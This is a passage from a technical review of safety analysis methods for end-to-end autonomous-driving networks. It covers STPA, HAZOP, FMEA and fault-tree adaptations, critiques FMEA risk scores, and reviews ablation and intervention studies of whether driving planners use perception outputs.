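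Most of this newer work extends STPA to the system around the model. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) analyse a single feature, the emergency manoeuvre that steers a car out of danger. They combine STPA with a conventional risk assessment and a state machine that traces how a hazard becomes a loss, and use the result to generate test scenarios. Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) maps the control structure of a whole fleet and adds visual monitoring as feedback, including remote operators who watch the cars' camera feeds. Studies of machine learning outside driving also look beyond the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) counts redundant sensors, checks on inputs and outputs, and human oversight as controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which covers the most capable general AI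 systems, requires safeguards and oversight to match the abilities of the deployed model.

*AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind UniSTPA, combines STPA with cause trees and with models of the algorithms inside each module of an autonomous vehicle. Its case study, on driverless vehicles in a port, produced 84 pairs of a performance limitation and a triggering condition, along with a partial cause tree for the planning and control module. A performance limitation is a weakness that is always present, such as poor detection of low obstacles, and a triggering condition, such as heavy rain, exposes it. A cause tree works backwards from an unwanted result, and its branches can be any condition that contributes to that result, so the analyst does not have to decide whether a feature or a kernel size is a control action.

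## What do HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees find inside the model?

HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis don't require an analyst to decide what controls what, so they avoid the difficulty that DeepSTPA and UniSTPA have with internal signals. A HAZOP team, for example, can apply its guide words to the features that pass between two parts of a network. Two groups have adapted these methods to neural networks and produced useful lists of what might go wrong inside a model, but the numbers attached to those lists are much weaker evidence than they appear.

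### HILLS and the underwater vehicle

Qi, Conmy and colleagues introduced HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a year before some of them published DeepSTPA. An ordinary HAZOP team divides a system into nodes, each with its own function, and applies the guide words to attributes of each node, as in "no data" or "wrong value". HILLS repeats this at three levels: the whole system, the development lifecycle and the inside of the network.

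The example is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a docking station. Its camera images go to YOLO, a common object-detection network, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path. The table gives one row from each level.

| Level | Node | Deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance |
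| Lifecycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Sanity check on the labels |
| Inner network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer | Choose an appropriate type of pooling |

Qi, Conmy and colleagues call the entries at the lifecycle and inner levels latent hazards, because a wrong label or a lost feature can't hurt anyone until it affects how the vehicle moves. This category fits a badly chosen layer setting better than DeepSTPA's "unsafe control action" does.

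The inner-network row describes a real mechanism. A pooling layer shrinks the grid of features by merging neighbours, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After four such layers, a distant dock 16 pixels wide is only one cell wide, and the markings that show which way it faces may be lost. But the row doesn't specify which setting is unsuitable or for which objects, and nobody can test whether a type of pooling is "appropriate". A usable version could require the network to find a dock 16 pixels wide in 99% of test images, for example. Another row requires the kernel size to match the "dataset size", although the number of images has no obvious bearing on how wide the kernel should be.

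HILLS also changes the guide words. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data in HILLS. "Part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. HILLS also adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (data an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (data nobody can label). This list depends heavily on the people who wrote it. As *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out, HAZOP has no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field.

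HILLS treats each layer as a node in networks of up to five layers, and divides larger networks into functional blocks. Its inner analysis of YOLO uses two blocks, feature extraction and object detection. Qi, Conmy and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at higher levels, so a team can skip the inner level if it has already dealt with every hazard elsewhere.

### Linking the levels with probabilities

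The analyst still has to connect a fault in a layer to a movement of the vehicle. In HILLS, the analyst first looks for shared guide words, so "no localisation" at one level suggests a link to "no action" at another. Qi, Conmy and colleagues admit that this works only when experts happen to choose identical words. Even then, a shared word only gives the analyst a reason to look for a causal link.

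Their other proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading into it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of training sets contain bad labels, and a neural network extracts features wrongly in 30% of cases with bad labels and 5% of cases without. The overall chance of wrong extraction is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. If testers then observe wrong extraction, the chance that the labels were bad rises from 10% to 0.03 / 0.075, or 40%. UniSTPA lists possible causes without a way to choose among them. With a calculation like this, engineers would at least know which to check first.

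HILLS does not yet provide that calculation for a real system. The published fragment covers only a few security threats and uses illustrative probabilities. Qi, Conmy and colleagues suggest setting the probability of a threat with no incoming arrows to 100%, so the diagram does not estimate how likely an attack is.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) comes closer to real numbers for a similar underwater vehicle. Its HAZOP takes the flow from object detection to path planning, applies "wrong value", and identifies misclassification as a cause of collision. The analysts turn this result into a chain of events, and the chain becomes one path in a fault tree. They then estimate the probability of misclassification, defined as

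λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*,

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network misclassifies image *x* and 0 otherwise, and *Op*(*x*) is the probability density of that image in actual use. An error on a common image therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one. The estimate comes from simulated missions and has an upper confidence bound.

The definition treats successive images as independent, which is a poor assumption for video. If a driving model misses 1% of vans in single frames, independence would make 30 misses in a row, or one second of video, practically impossible. But a van that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the model may miss it for the whole second.

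### HySAFE-AI and its failure table

In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), Pitale, Frtunikj and three colleagues, all at NVIDIA, apply FMEA and fault trees to end-to-end driving. They needed a model with enough visible structure to analyse, so they assembled a reference architecture on paper from two published models that generate driving video, GAIA-2 and GenAD.

An encoder compresses the camera images into latent features. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, gradually turns noisy features into those of a likely future scene. Inside this model, a network called a U-Net extracts features, and temporal attention relates each moment to earlier ones. Text commands can steer the process. A decoder turns the resulting features into video, and a small planning network produces the waypoints.

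Each row of the FMEA links a standard guide word to a general AI failure mode, and then to what that failure would look like on the road. For example, "incorrect value" is linked to "hallucination", which in driving means perceiving a pedestrian or obstacle that does not exist. Several rows concern quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on the car's computer. The scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) range from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect.

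| Failure | Guide word | S | O | D | S × O × D | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized denoiser invents objects | Incorrect value | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Temporal attention mispredicts motion | Incorrect value or timing | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data lack new kinds of road user | Missing value | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Unquantized denoiser invents objects | Incorrect value | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
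| Quantized U-Net misses road edges | Incorrect or missing value | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Planner outputs impossible manoeuvres | Value too high or low | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Model misunderstands a text command | Incorrect value | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Labels or calibration data are corrupt | Incorrect value | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

The failure modes are more specific than those in HILLS, and the quantization rows add failures that an analyst who studies only the full-size model would miss. The guide words contribute less, because "incorrect value" appears in six of the eight rows, much as "provided, but wrong" covers nearly every internal error in STPA.

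The denoiser rows also don't show how the failure would affect the plan. They describe phantom objects in the predicted images, but in the reference architecture the planner takes its input from the encoder and U-Net, not from the decoded video. The video could therefore show a phantom pedestrian that doesn't change the plan, or look fine when the plan is wrong.

### What the risk priority number is worth

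FMEA teams multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to fix first. For the quantized denoiser, Pitale and colleagues set severity at 9 because a false obstacle could trigger an emergency manoeuvre, occurrence at 7 because unfamiliar inputs are frequent, and detection at 4 because the invented objects can look plausible. Its risk priority number is 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, compared with 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 for the unquantized denoiser.

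The 90-point gap comes from two judgements of one point each. Raising occurrence from 6 to 7 increases the score from 162 to 189, and raising detection from 3 to 4 increases it to 252. Pitale and colleagues say that the scores are expert judgement. They did not run the two versions on the same scenes and count phantom objects, so the increase of more than 50% is not a measurement of how much worse quantization makes the problem.

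Multiplying such scores is also unsound. The scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, summarise other problems from the engineering literature. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and very different risks can share the same product. For example, a minor fault that happens often and is nearly undetectable, scored 4 × 7 × 9, also gets 252.

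In the HySAFE-AI table, ranking failures by the product even reverses the order of severity. The four failures with a severity of 10 take the bottom four places, below every failure with a 9. For example, a planner that commands a 90-degree turn at highway speed ranks below a training set without e-scooters. According to Quality Digest (2020), the car industry's older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. By that rule, all eight failures in the table need attention.

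The car industry had moved away from the risk priority number well before HySAFE-AI. AIAG (2008), an American industry association, suggested that teams should not use it as the primary means of assessing risk. The handbook that AIAG (2019) published with its German counterpart replaced it with Action Priority, a set of lookup tables in which severity carries the most weight.

The improvement after mitigation deserves even more caution. Severity and occurrence stay the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from detection falling to 1, the best possible score. Most of these reductions rely on checks that run while the car drives, called the Policy Monitor and Safety Evaluator. A score of 1 implies that the checks catch practically every failure, but Pitale and colleagues report no measurements of how many they catch. If detection for the top entry fell only to 2, the product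 of the three scores would be 126, not 63.

Some of the mitigations do not detect anything. Quantization-aware training simulates the loss of precision during training so that the network learns to cope with it, which should make failures rarer. Pitale and colleagues nonetheless credit it with better detection and leave the occurrence score at 5. They treat updating old training data the same way. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary of the joint handbook, lists confirming that an action was effective among the required steps, but the HySAFE-AI scoring omits this step.

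Evidence from hospitals suggests that expert scores can be very inaccurate. Shebl and colleagues had two teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents from the hospitals' own records. Nine incidents were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. The teams' probability scores showed little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The sample is small and staff don't report every incident. But omitted doses are a familiar failure, and experts on a new kind of neural network have less experience to draw on than hospital staff do.

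Engineers could measure two of the three FMEA scores. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores in a radiation oncology clinic* proposes estimating occurrence and detection from a clinic's own data. For a driving model, a team could replay recorded drives, count the phantom objects to estimate occurrence, and record the share that the monitor flags to estimate detection.

### From single to multiple points of failure

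A conventional fault tree would show an end-to-end model as one node. Pitale and colleagues divide that node into failures such as latent-space errors and mispredicted motion, and trace how these lead to an unsafe outcome. Several are single-point failures, meaning any one of them can cause that outcome alone. With the monitors added, the car does something unsafe only if the model fails and the monitors miss the failure, so these become dual-point or multiple-point failures.

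In a fault tree, this change replaces a direct path with an AND gate. Suppose the model fails in one of 1,000 merges and the monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, both happen in one of 100,000 merges. But the monitor may see the same washed-out image as the model. If it misses half of the model's failures, both happen in one of 2,000 merges, and the monitor has halved the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. The tree has the same structure in both cases. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying component reliabilities without support for independence. They discuss systems of several AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to a model and its monitor.

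### Three objections to the classical methods

Pitale and colleagues begin with three reasons why FMEA and fault trees do not fit large neural networks. HySAFE-AI answers them only in part.

The objection about abstraction is that classical methods deal with parts that either work or fail, whereas a network's features vary continuously and its failures are statistical deviations. HySAFE-AI responds by naming failures where they become visible, such as detecting an object that does not exist. That makes the analysis possible, but the table has no threshold at which a deviation becomes a failure. The analyst has to set one somewhere between a harmless error, such as placing a van 20 centimetres from its true position, and a harmful one, such as placing it a lane away.

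Causal opacity is the harder problem. In HySAFE-AI, Pitale and colleagues write that networks with millions of interacting parameters have no clear causal chains, yet their FMEA has a "caused by" column with entries such as "limited training data". These can't both be quite right. A trained network computes its output step by step, so causes exist, and engineers can look for them by changing an input or a feature and seeing how the plan changes. HySAFE-AI includes no such experiments, so the causes it lists are hypotheses. It also requires access to the architecture, but the architecture alone does not reveal what the features encode.

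Their remaining objection is that a network's behaviour changes with the context and the sequence of inputs. The table includes mispredicted motion, and the mitigations include a check that predictions are consistent over time. However, each failure has one fixed occurrence score, whether the road is clear or covered in snow. The remedy for outdated training data is to retrain the model and send the update to cars, but retraining may change every other score in the table. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any such change because the earlier evidence may no longer hold, and in a jointly trained model every part could be affected.

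### The merging van again

In the UniSTPA paper, Kou and colleagues rate HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees as "weak" for learning-based systems, and STPA as "moderate". The four methods are more evenly matched when applied to the van that merges ahead while the car keeps its speed.

| Method | What an analyst would probably find | What the analyst could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The van's token is absent, late or wrong, or its forecast path is incomplete | A planner that receives correct signals and still keeps its speed, unless the planner is also a node |
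| FMEA | Temporal attention predicts that the van will stay on the ramp; quantization erases the van | Several small errors that are harmful only together |
| Fault tree | The combinations that end in a crash, such as a missed van and a driver who does not brake | Any hazard that nobody has chosen as the top event |
| STPA | Braking that comes too late or stops too soon; a driver who assumes the car has seen the van | The particular mechanism inside the network |

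STPA has the advantage over FMEA when delays add up. Suppose perception takes half a second to place the van in the car's lane, and prediction and the planner each add another half second. Any one of these delays alone would leave a gap of 25 metres, well above the 17-metre minimum, but all three together would leave only 15 metres. An FMEA that examines one part at a time could pass all three. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists missed interactions between failures as a limitation of FMEA. An STPA analyst starts from the late brake command and so has to account for the total delay.

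Quantization is the opposite case, in which the HySAFE-AI table points to a possible cause that STPA does not. The car's computer may run a less precise copy of the network that engineers tested. An STPA analyst would ask why the model's process model was wrong, but nothing in the method would lead them to this explanation. Engineers can check it easily by replaying the merge with both the full-precision and quantized models. If only the quantized model keeps its speed, quantization is the place to start repairs.

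## Do the named modules do what the analysis assumes?

Most of the other causes that these analyses list can't be checked as simply as quantization. They rest on the assumption that if perception gets the van wrong, the plan goes wrong as a result, and that if perception gets the van right, the planner uses what perception found. Joint training doesn't guarantee either part, and experiments since 2023 have found models in which each fails.

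### Presence, decodability and reliance

Three claims about an internal representation are easy to confuse. The merging van's speed and the agent token that stands for the van serve as an example.

The speed is *present* in the token if tokens for fast vans differ systematically from tokens for slow ones. This condition is easy to meet, since even successive camera images contain the van's speed. The presence of the speed alone does not show that the planner uses it.

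The speed is *decodable* if a particular decoder can read it with acceptable error. UniAD's own decoding networks do this when they output a box with a speed attached. An engineer can also train a probe by freezing the model, collecting tokens *h* for vehicles of known speed, fitting a formula such as *v* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and measuring its error on held-out recordings. A successful probe is evidence that the speed is both present and decodable, but a failed one doesn't prove the speed is absent, because it may be there in a form that a simple formula can't read. A large probe's success can mislead, because the probe may compute the speed from information that the driving model never combines.

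The planner *relies* on the speed if changing it in the token, with everything else fixed, changes the plan. Only an intervention can establish this, such as ablation, which removes a feature, or activation patching, which replaces features from one input with the corresponding features from another. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies networks for routing problems, recommends probing before intervening. It describes a 2024 study that did both on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Probes showed that the network encodes the best move several turns ahead, and patching confirmed that its output depends on this information, but only in certain board states. A driving planner could similarly rely on an agent token during a merge but not on an open road.

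The decoded boxes support only the first two claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) makes the same criticism of extra output heads and written reasoning, because they do not identify the features a planner uses. The criticism applies equally to probes that predict failures, such as the one Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*.

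### A planner with no cameras

Much of the evidence comes from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it for open-loop evaluation with two main scores. The L2 error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's actual positions, usually over three seconds. The collision rate is the share of plans that overlap a recorded road user.

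*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a planner that receives no sensor images. Its input is 21 numbers that give the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a route command. With recent positions alone, its L2 error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut this to 0.49, velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29, compared with a published 0.37 for VAD.

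AD-MLP's score is open to doubt. Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past positions because they might leak the answer (*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2023), and other researchers found that the released version had trained on leaked data. The route command also comes from the recorded future, since "turn left" means the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. But the main result still holds, because the version by Li and colleagues, which uses only the car's current motion and the command, had an error of 0.35 metres, against 0.37 for VAD on the same scoring. This is probably because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing its current motion is usually a good guess.

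The guess is much worse when the car turns or changes lanes. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) retrained AD-MLP without the leak and tested it on 686 such frames. Its collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.15% for UniAD and 0.34% for VAD. Its L2 error was still slightly lower than theirs, so a team that looked only at L2 would have preferred AD-MLP, even though it has no perception input.

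AD-MLP reveals a weakness in the benchmark, but it cannot show whether a planner with cameras uses them. Testing that requires altering the inputs of a trained model.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues fed the official VAD model damaged images or a false speed. The planner in this version of VAD directly receives the car's *ego status* (its velocity, acceleration and rate of turn). Higher detection and map scores mean better perception. The curb rate is the share of plans that cross a road boundary.

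| Input | Detection | Map | L2 error (m) | Collision rate | Curb rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Artificial rain | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| Blank images | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed × 1.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 47.0 | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

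When the images are blank, perception finds nothing, yet the L2 error grows by only 9 centimetres. Halving the stated speed puts the plan off by more than three metres, even though perception works as well as before. Setting the stated speed to zero about doubles that error, as it would if the planner multiplied the stated speed by time. The images still contain evidence of the true speed, but it evidently doesn't correct the plan.

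Li and colleagues describe planning with blank images as "largely unaffected". That is fair for the L2 error but too strong for safety, because the collision rate rises by more than half and the curb rate by about as much, so the planner does make some use of the images. Sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself. Any planner needs to know the car's speed, and even a perfect one would place its waypoints too close if the speed reading were half the true value. An analyst should worry about the combination of a strong response to speed and such a weak response to everything the cameras show.

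The shortcut can also affect what the model learns. Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner without object or lane labels, and compared its BEV features with and without ego status. The features were most active in the area ahead of the car when the planner had no ego status, but close around the car and often behind it when ego status was added. Li and colleagues conclude that the model given ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

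*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) traces the shortcut to the architecture. VAD and similar models mix ego status into the BEV features well before any part labelled "planning", so the supposed perception output already contains the car's own motion. The paper's alternative, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds BEV features without ego status and plans from the scene, and the other plans mainly from the car's motion. A fusion module combines the two.

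AdaptiveAD reduces the dependence on ego status but leaves most of it. With the speed set to zero, its L2 error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, while the error of Tang and colleagues' reimplementation of VAD rose from 0.61 to 5.54. AdaptiveAD's error was smaller, but both grew about ninefold. Some ego status may also leak back into the scene branch, because training pushes that branch's features toward those of the other branch. Tang and colleagues argue from the network's design that the leak is negligible. Training a probe to predict the car's speed from the scene branch would test this directly.

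### Removing the connections between modules

Weng and colleagues ran the most direct test of the connections between modules. They started with UniAD, standardised the scoring, and built versions with particular connections removed.

| Version | L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.83 | 0.40% |
| Without the link from mapping to motion prediction | 0.75 | 0.30% |
| Without the step that adjusts plans to avoid occupied cells | 0.74 | 0.16% |
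| Without either | 0.53 | 0.13% |
| Also without the link from motion prediction to planning | 0.57 | 0.20% |

Two of the connections were harmful. The link from mapping passed on noisy features from an early stage, and the adjustment step, which was not used in training, often produced zigzag plans near groups of objects. The planner in the last version receives only the BEV features and the route command, yet it does better than the full UniAD.

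PARA-Drive, the model that Weng and colleagues built from these results, runs mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning in parallel. Each module reads the BEV features, and none passes its output to the others. Engineers can switch off the other three modules and leave only planning running while the car drives, which makes the model nearly three times faster than earlier designs. In such a model, a wrong forecast for the van can't cause a wrong plan, because the planner never receives the forecast. A causal scenario in which the planner acts on a bad forecast would therefore describe a signal that doesn't exist. The forecast and the plan may still both be wrong for the same reason, such as a fault in the BEV features.

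The modules still matter during training because their errors shape the shared features. Leaving out occupancy prediction raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64% and the share of plans that left the road from 0.32% to 4.19%. Leaving out mapping slightly improved the L2 error and the collision rate, but more than doubled the share of plans that strayed from the correct lane. A hazard analysis of PARA-Drive should therefore put these modules in the development part of the control structure, not in the path that produces the plan.

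Weng and colleagues also cut the planner off from the BEV features and gave it one other source at a time, along with the route command.

| Planner's only source | L2 error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes from motion prediction | 1.10 | 0.97% |
| Tokens from motion prediction | 0.54 | 0.14% |
| Finished map | 1.59 | 1.22% |
| Map tokens | 0.58 | 0.20% |

The tokens are much more useful than the readable outputs decoded from them. The map result is odd because a map of lanes and road edges doesn't include the car's speed or the positions of other vehicles, yet a planner with only map tokens did about as well as one with all the BEV features. The most likely explanation is that the map tokens also contain information about the car's own motion, which the BEV features pick up from earlier frames, and perhaps about traffic. An analyst who compared the decoded map with the real road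 would therefore check only part of what the map module passes to the planner.

These versions are separate networks, so they show what a planner can do without but not what the original UniAD uses. A planner that has a connection may come to depend on it even if another planner could learn to work without it. *DriveTransformer* (2025) also objects that the PARA-Drive experiments use only open-loop tests, which do not measure actual planning ability. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) instead cites the same findings as grounds for pruning modules and holds that this need not hurt closed-loop performance.

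### Deleting one road user at a time

A finer intervention keeps the trained model as it is and removes single tokens. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, a research model that represents road users and lanes as tokens without a dense BEV grid. They replaced one token at a time with an average or empty one and measured how far the plan moved:

*r*ᵢ = ‖ *f*(*Q*, *e*) − *f*(*Q* without *i*, *e*) ‖,

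where *Q* is the set of tokens, *e* is the ego status and *f* is the planner. A large *r*ᵢ means that the plan relies on road user *i*, but not that it should. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate separately whether that road user could physically matter. The estimate uses its overlap with the car's path, the time to a possible collision and the type of object, all taken from the model's own perception output. They flag a token if it has a large effect on the plan and a low physical score.

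On average, road users that could matter had 9.5 times as much influence on SparseDrive's plan as those that could not. This is good evidence that agent tokens do much of what their name suggests. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant object, such as one at the roadside, moved the plan as much as a relevant vehicle did. Deleting the flagged tokens changed the standard L2 scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

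In an artificial benchmark where the status of every object was known, the method found irrelevant influences with an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next-best method that needs no training. F1 combines the share of flagged objects that were flagged correctly with the share of objects needing a flag that received one, and its maximum is 1. Guo and colleagues also found a flaw in the obvious way of scoring a repair, which is to delete irrelevant objects and check whether the plan stays steady. If the repair has already deleted objects by the same criterion, the test changes nothing and the repair gets a perfect score.

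The physical score can fail for the merging van. While the van is on the ramp and moving parallel to the highway, a short forecast from its current velocity may put it outside the car's path. A planner that slows down early for the van would then appear to rely on something irrelevant, and deleting the van's token would remove the caution we want. Perception errors also affect the score, so it can't assess a van that never got a token. Finally, the method divides each influence by the largest in the frame, so some object always scores 1, even if removing it moves the plan by a centimetre.

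Token deletion works only where there is a token to delete. For latent features without names, two papers from 2026 use sparse autoencoders. The numbers in a feature vector usually mix several meanings, because a network learns more features than the vector has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector *h* as a sum of directions,

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … ,

with many more directions *d* than *h* has numbers, but with most of the weights *z* at zero for any one scene. Ideally each direction then has a single meaning, such as "vehicle entering from the right". *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts of this kind from end-to-end driving models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* looks for the ones that a planner uses to produce trajectories. An analyst could use such directions to say what a latent signal contains, which DeepSTPA and UniSTPA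 leave open. But a name for a direction is still only a decoding. Someone has to set its weight to zero and see whether the car still brakes.

### Missing and misleading arrows

A control structure drawn from module names may include links that barely affect the plan, such as the one from VAD's perception to its planner in ordinary straight driving. It may also omit real dependencies, such as the effect of the speed reading on BEV features or of a roadside object on the plan.

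Both errors matter for the van. Suppose the car keeps its speed and the log shows that perception placed the van on the ramp when it was already in the lane. An analyst with the usual diagram would blame perception and require better detection of merging vehicles. But if the planner kept going mostly because its speed reading was 30 metres per second, the car could still hit the van after the team had doubled its training images of vans and passed the new detection test. The real cause would be a different scenario, in which the car's speed largely determines the plan even when perception correctly reports a slower vehicle ahead. An analyst working from the usual diagram would have no reason to list that scenario.

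Conversely, in a version of UniAD that reads the BEV grid directly, the planner might brake for a van that has no token. The missing token would then be less dangerous than the diagram suggests, and a monitor that checked only the tokens would raise a false alarm.

### Does closed-loop driving remove the shortcuts?

One could reply that imitation and open-loop scoring cause these shortcuts. In a recording, once the human driver begins to brake for the van, the speed reading falls, and a planner can match the recording by continuing the slowdown. In closed loop, no human brakes first, so a planner that waits for the speed to fall will hit the van. Training that penalises the crash should teach the planner to respond to the scene ahead.

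The argument is sound for testing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes, and reports evidence that standard open-loop protocols can hide closed-loop failures. Tang and colleagues repeated their speed test on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark where a higher driving score is better.

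| Speed reading | VAD: L2 error (m) | VAD: driving score | AdaptiveAD: L2 error (m) | AdaptiveAD: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 44.4 | 0.47 | 49.5 |
| Halved | 3.05 | 41.2 | 2.41 | 45.8 |
| × 1.5 | 3.22 | 22.8 | 2.74 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 14.6 | 4.08 | 19.9 |

Closed-loop tests can distinguish errors that look the same in open-loop tests. Halving the speed reading and raising it by half produce similar open-loop L2 errors in VAD, but in closed loop, halving it lowers the driving score by 7%, while raising it lowers the score by about half. AdaptiveAD's score falls by about 40% when the reading is raised, so its design helps somewhat, but both models still depend heavily on the speed reading in closed loop.

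There is much less evidence about closed-loop *training*. VAD and AdaptiveAD both learned by imitating recordings, so their results can't show what closed-loop training would change. Guo and colleagues mention two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose training hides the leading vehicle or the ego status to discourage shortcuts, but this is also imitation learning. Guan and colleagues regard reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, as a promising way to teach a model to recover from its own errors. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a planner by imitation, trains it further in closed loop, and runs the blank-image and false-speed tests before and after the closed-loop training.

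Closed-loop training rewards a safe outcome whatever route the information takes through the network, so even a good result would leave part of the problem unsolved. A planner might learn to brake for the van from the BEV grid alone. The car would be safer, but the arrow from the agent token to the planner would be just as misleading.

### A test for each arrow

An analyst can test an arrow before building causal scenarios on it. For the arrow from the van's agent token to the planner in a model such as UniAD, the analyst first writes a claim about a situation and a command: *when a slower vehicle merges close ahead, the token for that vehicle makes the planner brake.* The measure should relate to the hazard, and the position of the three-second waypoint does. At 30 metres per second, a plan that keeps its speed puts that waypoint 90 metres ahead, and one that brakes steadily at 3 m/s² puts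 it at 76.5 metres. If the token is responsible for all of the braking, removing it should move the waypoint forward by 13.5 metres.

The test needs simulated merges in which the model brakes, because otherwise there is no braking for the intervention to remove. For each merge, the analyst also simulates the same scene without the van, keeping the car's speed and recent motion the same. The analyst decodes the van's position and speed from the token to confirm that it contains them, then replaces the token with the one from the empty scene. This is safer than using a string of zeros, which may not have occurred in training and might affect the planner for that reason alone. The analyst then repeats the replacement with the BEV cells that the planner reads directly, and finally with both the token and the cells.

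| Token replaced | BEV cells replaced | Both replaced | What the analyst should draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking stops | Braking continues | Braking stops | The arrow from token to planner |
| Braking continues | Braking stops | Braking stops | An arrow from the BEV grid to the planner instead |
| Braking continues | Braking continues | Braking stops | Both arrows, since either is enough |
| Braking continues | Braking continues | Braking continues | Neither yet; something else causes the braking |

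In the last case, the analyst should check the other inputs, starting with the speed reading and the tokens for other vehicles that may be slowing down. If replacing either one stops the braking, the planner needs both arrows.

Two more runs guard against false results. The first puts the van's token and BEV cells into the empty scene, which should make the car brake. The second replaces the token of a vehicle on the far side of a barrier, which should change almost nothing. The team should set the pass mark in advance, for example that replacing the van's token moves the waypoint by at least 10 metres in 95 of 100 merges, while replacing the token of the vehicle behind the barrier moves it by less than 1 metre. The team should then repeat some of the merges in closed loop, making the replacement in every frame, to see whether the gap falls below the 17-metre minimum.

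Passing the test validates the model only for merges, so a causal scenario about a pedestrian needs its own test. The result also no longer applies once the team retrains the model.

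## Which internal signals can be checked, and against what?

Engineers can run the token-replacement test only before release, because it needs simulated scenes and repeated runs. An internal monitor has to work in the moving car, on scenes that nobody has labelled. A signal inside the model is worth monitoring if it meets four conditions:

- It is *readable*: a decoder or a person can turn it into a statement about the scene, with a known error.
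- It is *checkable*: there is something to compare that statement with, such as another sensor, an earlier frame or a law of motion.
- It is *relevant*: the plan depends on it, so an error in it can change what the car does.
- It is *timely*: the comparison finishes while the car can still act. In the highway merge, the car entered the hazardous state 1.3 seconds after the van moved over, so a check that takes a second leaves very little time to brake.

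| Signal | Readable | Checkable | Relevant | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded objects, lanes and occupancy | Yes, in metres and categories | Yes, against sensors, maps and earlier frames | Uncertain | Yes, if the decoders run in the car |
| Tokens | In part, through a decoder | Only the decoded part | Often, but it needs a test | Yes |
| Raw latent features | Only with a probe | Only against features from earlier drives | As a whole, but unknown for any one feature | Yes |
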